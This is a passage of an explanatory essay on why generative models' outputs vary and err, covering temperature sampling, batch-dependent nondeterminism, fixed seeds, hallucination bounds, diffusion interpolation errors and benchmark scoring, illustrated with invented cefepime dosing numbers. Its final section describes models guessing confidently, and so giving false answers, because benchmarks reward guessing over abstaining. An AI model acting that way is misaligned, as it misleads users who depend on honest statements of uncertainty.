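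A neural network trained on the same records might generate more realistic evenings, because nobody has built a constant rate into it. But it has no short list of assumptions about patients that the planner could check. Rathkopf makes the related point that researchers can often trace an error in a traditional model to a particular parameter, whereas in a deep network it is unclear whether any single parameter represents anything. This does not make the classical model more accurate. In this example it would badly underestimate the busiest hours, but the planner could find out why.

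Anyone with access to a language model's token probabilities can multiply them to get the exact probability of a particular answer. A doctor would want to know the probability of a wrong dose, which is a sum over every wording of every wrong dose, far too many to list. But the doctor could estimate it by Monte Carlo, sampling 10,000 answers to the same request and counting the wrong ones. The standard error would be as well known as in any other simulation, so sampling error is no special problem for generative models. The doctor would still lack a reason to expect a similar error rate for the next patient, because the new request would condition the model differently.

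### Why weather ensembles need calibration

Physics-based weather forecasting falls between sampling from a chosen distribution and sampling from a learned one. People write the equations, but nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere, and small differences at the start soon grow into different weather. Forecasters therefore run the equations many times from slightly different starting states, producing a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If 30 of 100 forecasts in an ensemble show rain tomorrow, the actual chance of rain may not be 30%.

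Rathkopf, following the philosopher Wendy Parker, objects that ensemble members are products of modelling choices, not random samples from a population in nature. The standard error for 30 out of 100 is 4.6 percentage points, but this only measures how much the figure might change if forecasters drew another ensemble in the same way. If the forecasters made the starting states too similar, the members will agree more than they should. The members may also all share a simplification in the equations that makes their forecasts too dry.

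Forecasters can deal with this by calibration, comparing their stated probabilities with what happened. They collect past days on which about 30% of the members had rain and count how often it rained. If it rained on 45% of those days, they announce 45% the next time. They can check whether this helps with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. In this invented example, a forecast of 30% scores 0.27 and one of 45% scores about 0.25. To be convincing, the comparison should be made on days that weren't used to work out the correction. Forecasts from SEEDS, a generative model that adds members to an ensemble, were corrected and tested in much the same way.

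Calibration on past days is useful only if tomorrow resembles them in the ways that affect the forecast. Rathkopf argues that someone has to know what those ways are, so a good record is not enough. For example, a correction worked out in mild winters might fail in a severe one. The calibrated forecast therefore has a weaker guarantee than the primality test, which needs no assumption about which numbers come next.

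### Which conditions a generative model can meet

All these methods need a question with a defined correct answer, such as whether a number is prime or whether it will rain tomorrow. Many requests to a generative model, including the one about the boy's cefepime, have no such answer.

Formal proof is a task where the condition holds. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. DonanımHaber's *Türk matematikçi Riemann hipotezini yapay zeka ile çözdü* reports that two independent organisations, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, examined the proof and are confident that it is correct. Experts must still check that the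 formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no non-standard assumptions. According to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*, flaws of this sort recently turned up in some Lean proofs that OpenAI published.

The randomness in Claude's output does not affect whether such a proof is valid. Anyone can verify a proof, like a witness in Rabin's test, regardless of how it was found. A Las Vegas algorithm is a random method that may fail to give an answer but never gives a wrong one. A language model combined with a sound proof checker is close to this, although nobody can say in advance how often it will find a proof.

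For most other tasks, no known theorem limits a language model's probability of failure on every question, as Rabin's does for every composite number. The model may be more like the Fermat test, which usually works but almost always fails on certain inputs. Mathematicians can describe those inputs, but nobody has a comparable description of the questions on which a chatbot fails.

Without a theorem, developers can validate a model against outcomes. This works well for weather forecasting, where new measurements arrive every day from many places. It is much harder for drug dosing in children with kidney failure, because there are few patients and a bad result may have causes other than the dose.

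The remaining condition is known dependence between draws, and generative models partly meet it. Runs on the same input, each with its own random numbers, are independent draws from the same distribution. If one run on input x fails with probability f(x), k runs all fail with probability f(x)ᵏ, the same formula as for repeated rounds of Miller–Rabin. Rabin proved that f(x) is at most 1/4 for every composite number, but a chatbot's f(x) may be close to 1 for some patients. Of the two dosing programs that each failed 5% of the time, the one that errs at random will give five wrong answers in a row for about three patients in 10 million. The one that always fails for the same patients will give five wrong answers for one patient in 20, and a vote among its answers won't correct them.

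Dependence between questions can also make a test less informative than its size suggests. Suppose a tester writes 10,000 questions by filling in 100 templates, and the model gets either all or none of a template's questions right. The test then contains only 100 independent draws. For a failure rate of 1%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.1 for 10,000 independent questions.

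## Why a generative model's answer changes between runs

Operators deliberately make language models random. The computers running them add further variation, which can change an answer even after the operator turns off the deliberate randomness.

### Deliberate sampling

Before each token, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits. The software then turns them into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the token's probability is

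pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The denominator sums over all tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose again that the model has written "cefepime 50 mg/kg every" and that only three tokens can follow. The scores are invented.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 60.2% | 78.5% |
| 12 | 1.3 | 29.9% | 19.4% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 9.9% | 2.1% |

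Halving the temperature doubles the scores in the formula to 4.0, 2.6 and 0.4. Raising e to these powers gives about 54.6, 13.5 and 1.5, so the probability of "8" is 54.6 divided by their total, or 78.5%. The tokens stay in the same order at every temperature, but the gaps between them grow as the temperature falls. At a temperature of 0.1, "8" is about 1,100 times as likely as "12". At zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

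To sample at a temperature of 1, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number up to 0.602 selects "8", one between 0.602 and 0.901 selects "12", and anything higher selects "6". The number normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, so the same seed and the same probabilities lead to the same token, and an operator can make a model's output repeatable without always choosing the most probable token.

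Some companies now discourage or prevent users from changing the temperature on recent commercial models. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 and warns that lower settings may cause looping or worse results on complex mathematics and reasoning. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, writes on his blog that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also ignore it, and that Google's later models will reject requests that include it.

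### Variation at temperature zero

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, yet the same prompt can produce different texts. The differences start with rounding. Many language models compute in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, where the total depends on the order of addition. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1.0 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again.

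A model adds many numbers to produce each token, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits these sums among its cores. Yuan and colleagues say the order of addition changes because of how these parallel calculations are scheduled. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, quoted and disputed this explanation. It points out that a GPU gives exactly the same result every time when it multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times. Some GPU programs add partial results in whatever order the cores finish, but the ones that compute a language model's output usually don't.

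According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order of addition depends on other people's requests. A server processes several users' requests together, in a batch, to make better use of the GPU. The size of the batch determines how the GPU's programs, called kernels, divide a sum. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, one core computes a + b, another computes c + d, and the GPU then combines the results. If three other requests arrive at the same time, there is enough work to give each core whole sums, so one core adds a, b, c and d in turn.

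A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will return the same answers. But a user controls only one of those requests and cannot see how busy the server is. By the definition of determinism used so far, the server is deterministic if its input is everybody's requests, but not if its input is one user's prompt.

These rounding differences are tiny, so they change the output only when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one configuration. On another, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token changes, the model generates every later token from different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again in batches of varying size. The first few hundred tokens were typically identical, but after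 the first difference, most of the answers differed again almost immediately.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

To test its explanation, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

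All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of New York City. Most of the variation came later, as the 992 answers split again. The experiment counted different texts, not errors, so it doesn't measure how often a reader would have been misinformed.

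The company then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. Since nothing else about the task had changed, this is strong evidence that batch size caused the variation here. The new kernels also slowed the server down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant kernels. An improved version of one kernel reduced the time to 42 seconds.

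Changes in wording can change a model's accuracy. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12, which is fewer than three problems because the competition has only 30. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point. When they switched to 32-bit numbers, which have far less rounding error, the standard deviations fell to zero and 0.12 points. These results measure variation between configurations, which is not quite the same as variation between runs, but *Stochastic CHAOS* cites measurements in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero.

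### The price of identical answers

Engineers spent much of 2026 trying to make repeatable generation faster. Gond and colleagues measured how much the batch-invariant kernels can slow a server. With 11 ordinary requests, their server generated 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to about 415. Their alternative generates text in the normal way and then recomputes it in groups of a fixed size. If a token differs, the server discards the text from that point and generates it again. More than half of the requests needed no such correction, and requests that do not need to be repeatable skip the check.

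Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch size constant by filling empty places with dummy entries. This let their servers process 15–324% more than batch-invariant kernels did. Their guarantee holds only for the same hardware and software, because a new GPU or kernel version may do the arithmetic differently.

Some software that vendors describe as deterministic is not fully deterministic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) formally defines determinism as producing scores that are identical to the last bit at every position in the answer whenever the model, configuration, prompt and state of the random-number generator are the same. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, each in two configurations. With a Llama model, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. With a Gemma model, all four failed some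 comparisons in every category, including when the server reused stored work from an earlier request. A mismatch in the last bit will often leave the text unchanged, so these results do not show how often users would notice a difference.

Qin and colleagues built a system and proved, with software that checks each step, that scheduling and stored work cannot affect its scores. The system passed all 5,488 comparisons, though it was slower than the standard modes of both programs. They point out that a system can meet their definition and still compute the wrong thing.

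Customers of a commercial service can make a model's answers repeatable only as far as the provider allows. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports that the provider's answers varied even when requests included a fixed seed, and it gives confidence intervals for this reason.

### Whether the errors come from sampling

Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, writes that AI systems can make any type of mistake and come with no guarantees of correctness, and that this "stems intrinsically from their structure as sampling methods". If that were right, a model should avoid many of its mistakes when it doesn't sample.

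Suppose that an operator has solved all the numerical problems above, so that the input x and the seed s together determine the answer. Let g(x, s) be 1 if that answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The probability of failure on input x, which earlier sections called f(x), is the average of g(x, s) over all seeds. Now the operator draws one seed at random and uses it for every request from then on. The failure rate with that seed is Σ P(x) g(x, s). Its expected value, before the operator has drawn the seed, is

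E[Σ P(x) g(x, s)] = Σ P(x) E[g(x, s)] = Σ P(x) f(x)

The right-hand side is the failure rate of the model when it samples afresh on each run. Fixing the seed makes the model repeatable without changing its expected failure rate.

In this invented example, the next patient is equally likely to be any of ten, A to J, and there are only ten seeds. A cross marks a wrong dose.

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | f(x) |
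|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 0% |
| B | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 0% |
| C | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 0% |
| D | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 0% |
| E | · | · | × | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 10% |
| F | · | · | · | · | · | · | × | · | · | · | 10% |
| G | · | · | × | · | · | · | · | × | · | · | 20% |
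| H | × | · | · | · | × | · | · | · | · | · | 20% |
| I | · | · | × | · | × | × | · | · | · | × | 40% |
| J | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | 100% |
| Failure rate with this seed | 20% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% |

Crosses mark wrong doses in 20 of the table's 100 cells. A model that samples afresh picks a random cell in the patient's row, so on average it gives a wrong dose 20% of the time. Fixing the seed restricts the model to one column. The average error rate across columns is still 20%, but each patient's result no longer changes between runs. With seed 3, patients E, G, I and J always get a wrong dose, while the other six never do.

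Learning theorists use the same step in proofs. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026), for example, fixes a classifier's random choices once and obtains a deterministic classifier with the same bound on its error, under several assumptions about the inputs.

The operator might test all ten seeds and keep seed 2, which fails only for patient J. This would help if the same ten patients came back with exactly the same requests, but seed 2 probably did well by luck and may have no advantage for new patients. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) compared models' benchmark scores under 16 fixed seeds and found that the choice of seed mattered most on small sets of questions. If a seed's result for one patient is independent of its result for the next, the seeds' failure rates get closer together as the number of patients grows. With 1,000 patients in the same proportions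 as the table, almost every seed would have a failure rate between 18% and 22%.

A frozen seed can also make errors less independent. Suppose that the dosing interval is always the 20th token of the answer, and that the frozen seed always gives 0.95 as the 20th random number. At a temperature of 1, every patient with the probabilities in the first table would then get cefepime every six hours. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) analyses this problem for classifiers that answer yes or no at random. Using one random threshold for everybody leaves the expected share of yes answers unchanged, but the actual share can be far off. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) describes a method that in effect gives each input its own fixed threshold, which makes large errors in the total less likely. However, Wu and colleagues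 prove that this method can treat nearly identical people very differently. A hospital that froze its model's randomness would similarly have to choose between risking the same error in many patients and risking different doses for two similar children.

Dobriban partly concedes the point in a footnote. He says a language model at temperature zero is deterministic but still lacks correctness, which he attributes to the original model being a black box, without mentioning sampling.

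His claim is partly true. The temperature formula gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from the full distribution could in principle write anything, including any wrong dose. The Miller–Rabin test could also in principle accept any composite number, but the probability of that error has a proven limit. No such limit has been proven for a language model, whether it samples or not.

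The result also applies to Hambrick and colleagues' complaint that non-deterministic output does not suit clinical use. If the chatbots in their study had used fixed random seeds, each would have recommended the same dose whenever an investigator repeated a prompt, but the chatbots' expected agreement with the medical literature would not have changed.

### Greedy decoding is a different rule

Fixing the random seed leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Greedy decoding alters them by putting all the probability on the highest-scoring token, which can raise or lower the failure rate.

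In the three-token example, if the right interval for a patient is eight hours, sampling at a temperature of 1 gets it wrong in about 40% of runs, and greedy decoding never does. If the right interval is 12 hours, sampling gets it wrong in 70% of runs and greedy decoding always does. Which method is better depends on the mix of patients who get these scores from the model. If 60% of them need eight hours, 30% need 12 and 10% need six, greedy decoding fails 40% of the time. Sampling succeeds with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%, so it fails 54% of the time. But if the patients are mainly people who clear the drug slowly and need 12 hours, greedy decoding does worse than sampling, because it gives them all eight hours.

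For longer answers, choosing the most probable token at each step, which is called greedy decoding, may not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose an answer can begin with "Give" (55% probability) or "Start" (45%). After "Give", two doses are equally likely, so each of those answers has a probability of 27.5%. After "Start", one dose has a probability of 90%, so that answer has a probability of 40.5%. Greedy decoding misses this more probable answer because it begins with "Give".

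Google's warning about looping suggests that greedy decoding may work poorly for some newer reasoning models, although the guide includes no measurements. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers per question, if resources allow, and reporting the average with error bars. For researchers who can run a model only once, they suggest greedy decoding with 32-bit numbers.

### Uses of repeatability

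The clearest benefit of being able to reproduce a run is in finding faults. Suppose a doctor reports that the model recommended an infusion rate ten times too high, and that the model makes this mistake in one run out of 100. An engineer who repeats the prompt would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error again, by the 3/p rule. If the server had recorded the seed and could reproduce its own arithmetic, one run would be enough. The engineer could then change one detail of the prompt at a time, such as the patient's weight, and see which change makes the error disappear.

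Auditors could use the same records. A stored copy of an answer shows what the doctor read, and rerunning the request can confirm that the stated model produced it. Auditors can no longer confirm this by rerunning the request once the provider withdraws the model or replaces the hardware.

Developers also want repeatable output for regression tests, which check that a change to a program has not broken anything. If they speed up the server without altering the model, every answer should stay exactly the same, and if even one word changes, they know where to look. Gond and colleagues add that repeatable output helps developers isolate bugs that appear only with particular batches. A new version of the model is harder to test this way because most answers will change in some respect, and developers have to judge whether the new ones are acceptable.

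Repeatability can also stop people from trying again until they get the result they want. Wu and colleagues note that a randomized classifier that is right 99% of the time will probably make a mistake within a few hundred attempts at the same input. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a related reason to fix a classifier's random noise in advance: in critical decisions, the same input should get the same label every time. Repeatability is weak protection with a chatbot, because a user can get a new attempt by changing a word of the prompt.

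### Uses of variation

A second attempt can help if the model samples afresh each time. In the table of ten patients, one answer for patient I is wrong 40% of the time, but two independent answers are both wrong only 16% of the time. With the seed fixed at 3, both answers are always wrong. A second attempt is useful only if somebody can tell which of two different answers is right, and it doesn't help with patient J.

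Users can also treat variation as a warning. A doctor who saw ChatGPT's doses vary as widely as they did in Hambrick and colleagues' study would have good reason not to rely on any of them. With a frozen seed, the doctor would have received one of those doses three times and could have mistaken the repetition for confidence. Agreement between fresh samples is better evidence, though it cannot reveal a fixed error like patient J's.

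Operators can offer repeatable output to some users and varied output to others. Gond and colleagues argue that only some tasks, such as evaluation and auditing, need repeatable output, and that creative work benefits from variation. An operator with deterministic software could also draw a new seed for each request and record it. Users would then get a fresh answer each time, and an engineer could later reproduce any answer.

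## Errors that come from learning the distribution

In the table of ten patients, patient J got a wrong dose with every seed. Errors like this are already in the learned distribution before anyone samples from it. Some are copies of mistakes in the training data. Others are hallucinations, plausible but false outputs that the model produces itself. One kind of hallucination would occur even if every training text were true.

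### Plausible text and true text

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model to give the training texts high probability. It minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over those texts, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to text x, and this formula has no term for whether x is true.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) illustrates the consequence with a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a good predictor of text should give them a fair amount of probability in total. But if the model generates one without a source for it, it produces a plausible combination of person, food, place and day that is almost certainly false.

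### Estimating what the data left out

Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate how much probability a good predictor should reserve for facts that its data did not contain, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose that n facts are independent draws from some distribution. The missing mass is the probability that the next draw will be a fact that has not occurred yet. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of facts that occurred exactly once, divided by n. For example, if ten sentences about lunch each name one person, with Ana named four times, Ben three times, and Carla, Dev and Eli once each, the estimate is 3/10, so the next sentence has roughly a 30% chance of being about somebody new.

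To see why this works, let pᵢ be the probability of fact i. The chance that it occurs exactly once in n draws is n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all facts and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that fact i is absent from n − 1 draws is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the sum is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws, and one more draw hardly changes it. The estimate needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem which implies that an estimate from a million draws is within about 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass with 99% probability.

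### A lower bound for calibrated models

Kalai and Vempala use this estimate to derive a minimum rate of hallucination. Their theorem is about "factoids", statements whose truth nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch. It applies to a model that generates text without a prompt. It assumes that the training documents are independent draws from a world that doesn't change, and that each contains at most one factoid, always a true one. It also assumes that false factoids greatly outnumber true ones and that, after training, every factoid missing from the data is equally likely to be true.

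The model must also be calibrated, or nearly so. If it generates certain factoids with probability z each, they should on average have probability z in real text too. Then, for at least 99% of possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ m − c − 300 × (true factoids / false factoids) − 7/√n

Here m is the Good–Turing estimate, c measures how far the model is from perfect calibration, and n is the number of training documents.

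The missing mass is the share of real text made up of facts absent from the training data. A calibrated model can't give the facts in its training data much more probability than they have in real text, so roughly the missing mass is left for factoids outside the training data. Nearly all of those are false, and nothing in the data distinguishes the true ones. The third term accounts for the few true ones, and the last covers the error in the Good–Turing estimate.

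The result depends heavily on the type of fact. If half of all posts about lunch describe a meal that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of its statements about lunch. Published articles are usually mentioned in several places, so the lower bound on hallucinations about them is close to zero. Kalai and Vempala conclude that chatbots' invented references must have another cause, perhaps limited capacity. They also see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

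The bound has two practical weaknesses. Calibration here may be impossible to measure, because it concerns meanings, which people can word in countless ways. The third term is large unless falsehoods outnumber truths by many thousands to one. A person has one true birthday and 364 false ones (ignoring leap years), which makes this term about 0.82. At 99% confidence, the theorem therefore gives no useful bound for birthdays unless more than four-fifths of the facts occur only once.

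### From classifying answers to generating them

The 2025 paper allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know", and its correction for birthdays is much smaller. The paper compares generation with an easier task, deciding whether a given answer is valid. Half of the test cases are valid answers from the training distribution, and half are wrong answers chosen at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier by accepting an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/K, where K is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt.

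For error-free training data, Kalai and colleagues prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − k/K − δ

where k is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt. The term δ is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares how much probability the model and the training distribution each give to the set of accepted answers.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. If the classifier accepts a wrong answer, the model must generate that answer with probability above 1/K. The same answer makes up at most 1/(2K) of the test cases for that prompt, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error. If the classifier rejects valid answers with a total probability of q in the training distribution, they add q/2 to the classification error. The model gives rejected answers a total probability of at least q − δ. Valid answers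 account for at most k/K of this, because each prompt has at most k of them and the model gives each rejected answer a probability of at most 1/K, so wrong answers receive at least q − δ − k/K.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the accepted answers too much or too little probability overall, scaling their probabilities down or up would lower the training loss, so training would normally make that correction. In published measurements on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later training, which fits this account.

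### The birthday example

For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate. This is the number of prompts that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. They assume that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, and that there is only one way to write it. With 99% probability, whatever the training algorithm,

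generation error ≥ singleton rate − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose the training data consist of N statements of people's birthdays, 20% of the statements are about someone no other statement mentions, and δ is zero. K is 364. The last column gives a limit that Kalai and colleagues prove for one algorithm, which shows that the lower bound cannot be raised much.

| Training statements | People mentioned once | Minimum error, any algorithm | Maximum error, their algorithm |
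|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200,000 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 20 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 2 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The usual summary, that the model will be wrong at least 20% of the time, is therefore accurate only for very large data sets.

The algorithm in the last column memorises the birthdays of people mentioned once in the data and gets them all right. Its errors concern people who do not appear in the data. For them, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that answer occurs in the training distribution and otherwise picks a random date. The people mentioned once matter only because their number indicates how often questions about unmentioned people will come up.

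Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), then 15 June, then 1 January. All three answers were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

Greedy decoding might avoid some of these errors, but it can miss the most probable complete answer because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose a calibrated model says "I don't know" for 1% of unfamiliar people and spreads the other 99% evenly over the dates. Each date then has a probability of 0.27%, so "I don't know" is the most probable complete answer, and a model that always chose it would make no errors about these people. But if answers start with the month, each month has a probability of about 8%, so greedy decoding will name a month and then a day.

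### Between two groups of images

Diffusion models make a different sort of error. As they remove noise, they follow a learned version of the score function, which gives, at each point, the direction in which the probability density rises fastest and how steeply it rises. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. Some of the 100 million numbers it generated lay in the gaps between clusters, where there was no training data. When they used the true score function instead of the learned one, no such numbers appeared.

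The true score changes abruptly halfway between two clusters, because points on either side belong to different clusters. Neural networks tend to learn a smooth version, which leaves some generated points between the clusters. This happened less often with more training data and when the clusters were further apart.

In another experiment, each training image had three columns, one for a triangle, one for a square and one for a pentagon. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated images did. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced hands with missing or extra fingers. Aithal and colleagues think this has the same cause, though they could compare the learned score with the true one only for the simple clusters.

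A perfect score would not solve the problem. In practice, developers have only the training examples, and the exact score computed from those examples leads back to the examples themselves. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works this out for a training set of two numbers, −1 and 1. Near the end of the process, the exact score at a point x is approximately

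(nearest training number − x) / t

where t is the amount of noise remaining. Every point moves to −1 or 1, and the model only ever reproduces its data. Smoothing the jump at zero lets some points finish in between. Smoothing is therefore also how the model produces anything new. Whether an output between two training images is a good new image or a hand with six fingers depends on what the images show.

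Two results show this trade-off. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a standard model produced 128 near-copies of training images in 1,000 attempts, while models with a smoother score produced between 4 and 11. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) instead made the score sharper and reduced hallucinations by up to about 25%.

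Bhosale and colleagues also prove that the model's density at a distance d from the data is at least

C × exp(−Sd − Ld²/2)

C is the lowest density at the edge of the data, S is the largest size of the score, and L is the fastest rate at which the score can change. The bound is always above zero, but it may be tiny. With S = 10, L = 100 and d = 1, it is about 10⁻²⁶ times C.

### Filtering out unstable images

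At each step, a diffusion model predicts what the finished image will be. Aithal and colleagues noticed that this prediction settles towards the end for valid outputs and keeps changing for hallucinations. They therefore measured the prediction's variance over a range of steps and discarded outputs for which it was high. For the clusters on a line, the filter removed 95% of hallucinations and kept 98% of valid outputs. For the shapes, both figures were 95%, which would reduce the share of bad images from 5% to about 0.3%.

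The filter worked less well on hands, removing 80% of the faulty images and keeping 81% of the normal ones. The test set was small, with 40 faulty hands and 88 normal ones. After filtering, about 8 faulty and 71 normal hands would remain, so about one image in ten would still be faulty.

Filtering also matters for later models, whose training data may include generated images. When Aithal and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the previous model's output, the share of images with repeated shapes grew quickly. Filtering the images before each round slowed the growth.

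Aithal and colleagues define a hallucination as an output that is extremely improbable under the real data distribution. Rathkopf objects that in science, an output between known groups may be a discovery, and a filter that removes whatever is unlike the data might remove it too. He argues that outputs should be judged against the thing under study, such as the actual molecule, and not the data about it. This is a good objection to the definition, but it less clearly applies to the filter Aithal and colleagues use, which measures whether the model's prediction settles. A new but valid structure might pass that test.

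### Can hallucinations be eliminated?

Rathkopf gives two arguments that neither a better architecture nor a massive increase in data will remove the errors that come from learning the distribution. First, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and no realistic training set could show which parts of such a space are genuine possibilities. A generative model has to produce outputs in regions where its data provide little information, so some will be wrong. Second, real data usually lie on thin surfaces within a much larger space of possible outputs, and a model that interpolates between two surfaces will sometimes produce something that lies on neither.

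The size of the space is not enough to support the first argument. There are about 10²⁰⁰ pairs of 100-digit numbers, and a short program multiplies every pair correctly. The argument also depends on the assumption that the model can't learn a rule from its data that gives the right answer in the remaining cases. This is true by construction for strangers' birthdays, but how far such rules go for proteins is an open question. The geometric argument is closer to what experiments have found, but in those experiments more data made interpolation rarer. Neither argument gives an error rate, and an error that is certain to happen eventually may still be rarer than the errors people accept from other systems.

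Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. They give the example of a program that answers what it can using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. Rathkopf could reply that this program isn't a generative model, since his definition requires complex outputs that go beyond the training examples. But a generative model can also decline to answer, and the bounds don't rule this out. They imply only that a model that avoids these errors can't be calibrated in the theorems' sense, because it will say "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training texts.

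Abstaining makes a model less useful, since a doctor who gets no answer has to find the dose elsewhere. Abstaining also works only if the model can tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which a model's internal state, its token probabilities or its answers to follow-up questions helped identify hallucinations. An image generator has no equivalent of "I don't know", although AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures, attaches confidence scores to its output.

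### How scoring rewards guessing

Models still guess after developers have trained them further to be helpful and accurate, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers compete on. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

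Suppose two models each know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. The first abstains on the other 300, while the second guesses and gets 30 right. The second scores 73% and the first 70%, even though the second has given 270 false answers and the first none.

The proposed remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero. The expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is

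p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). The cautious model would still have 700 points, while the guessing model would have 730 − 810 = −80.

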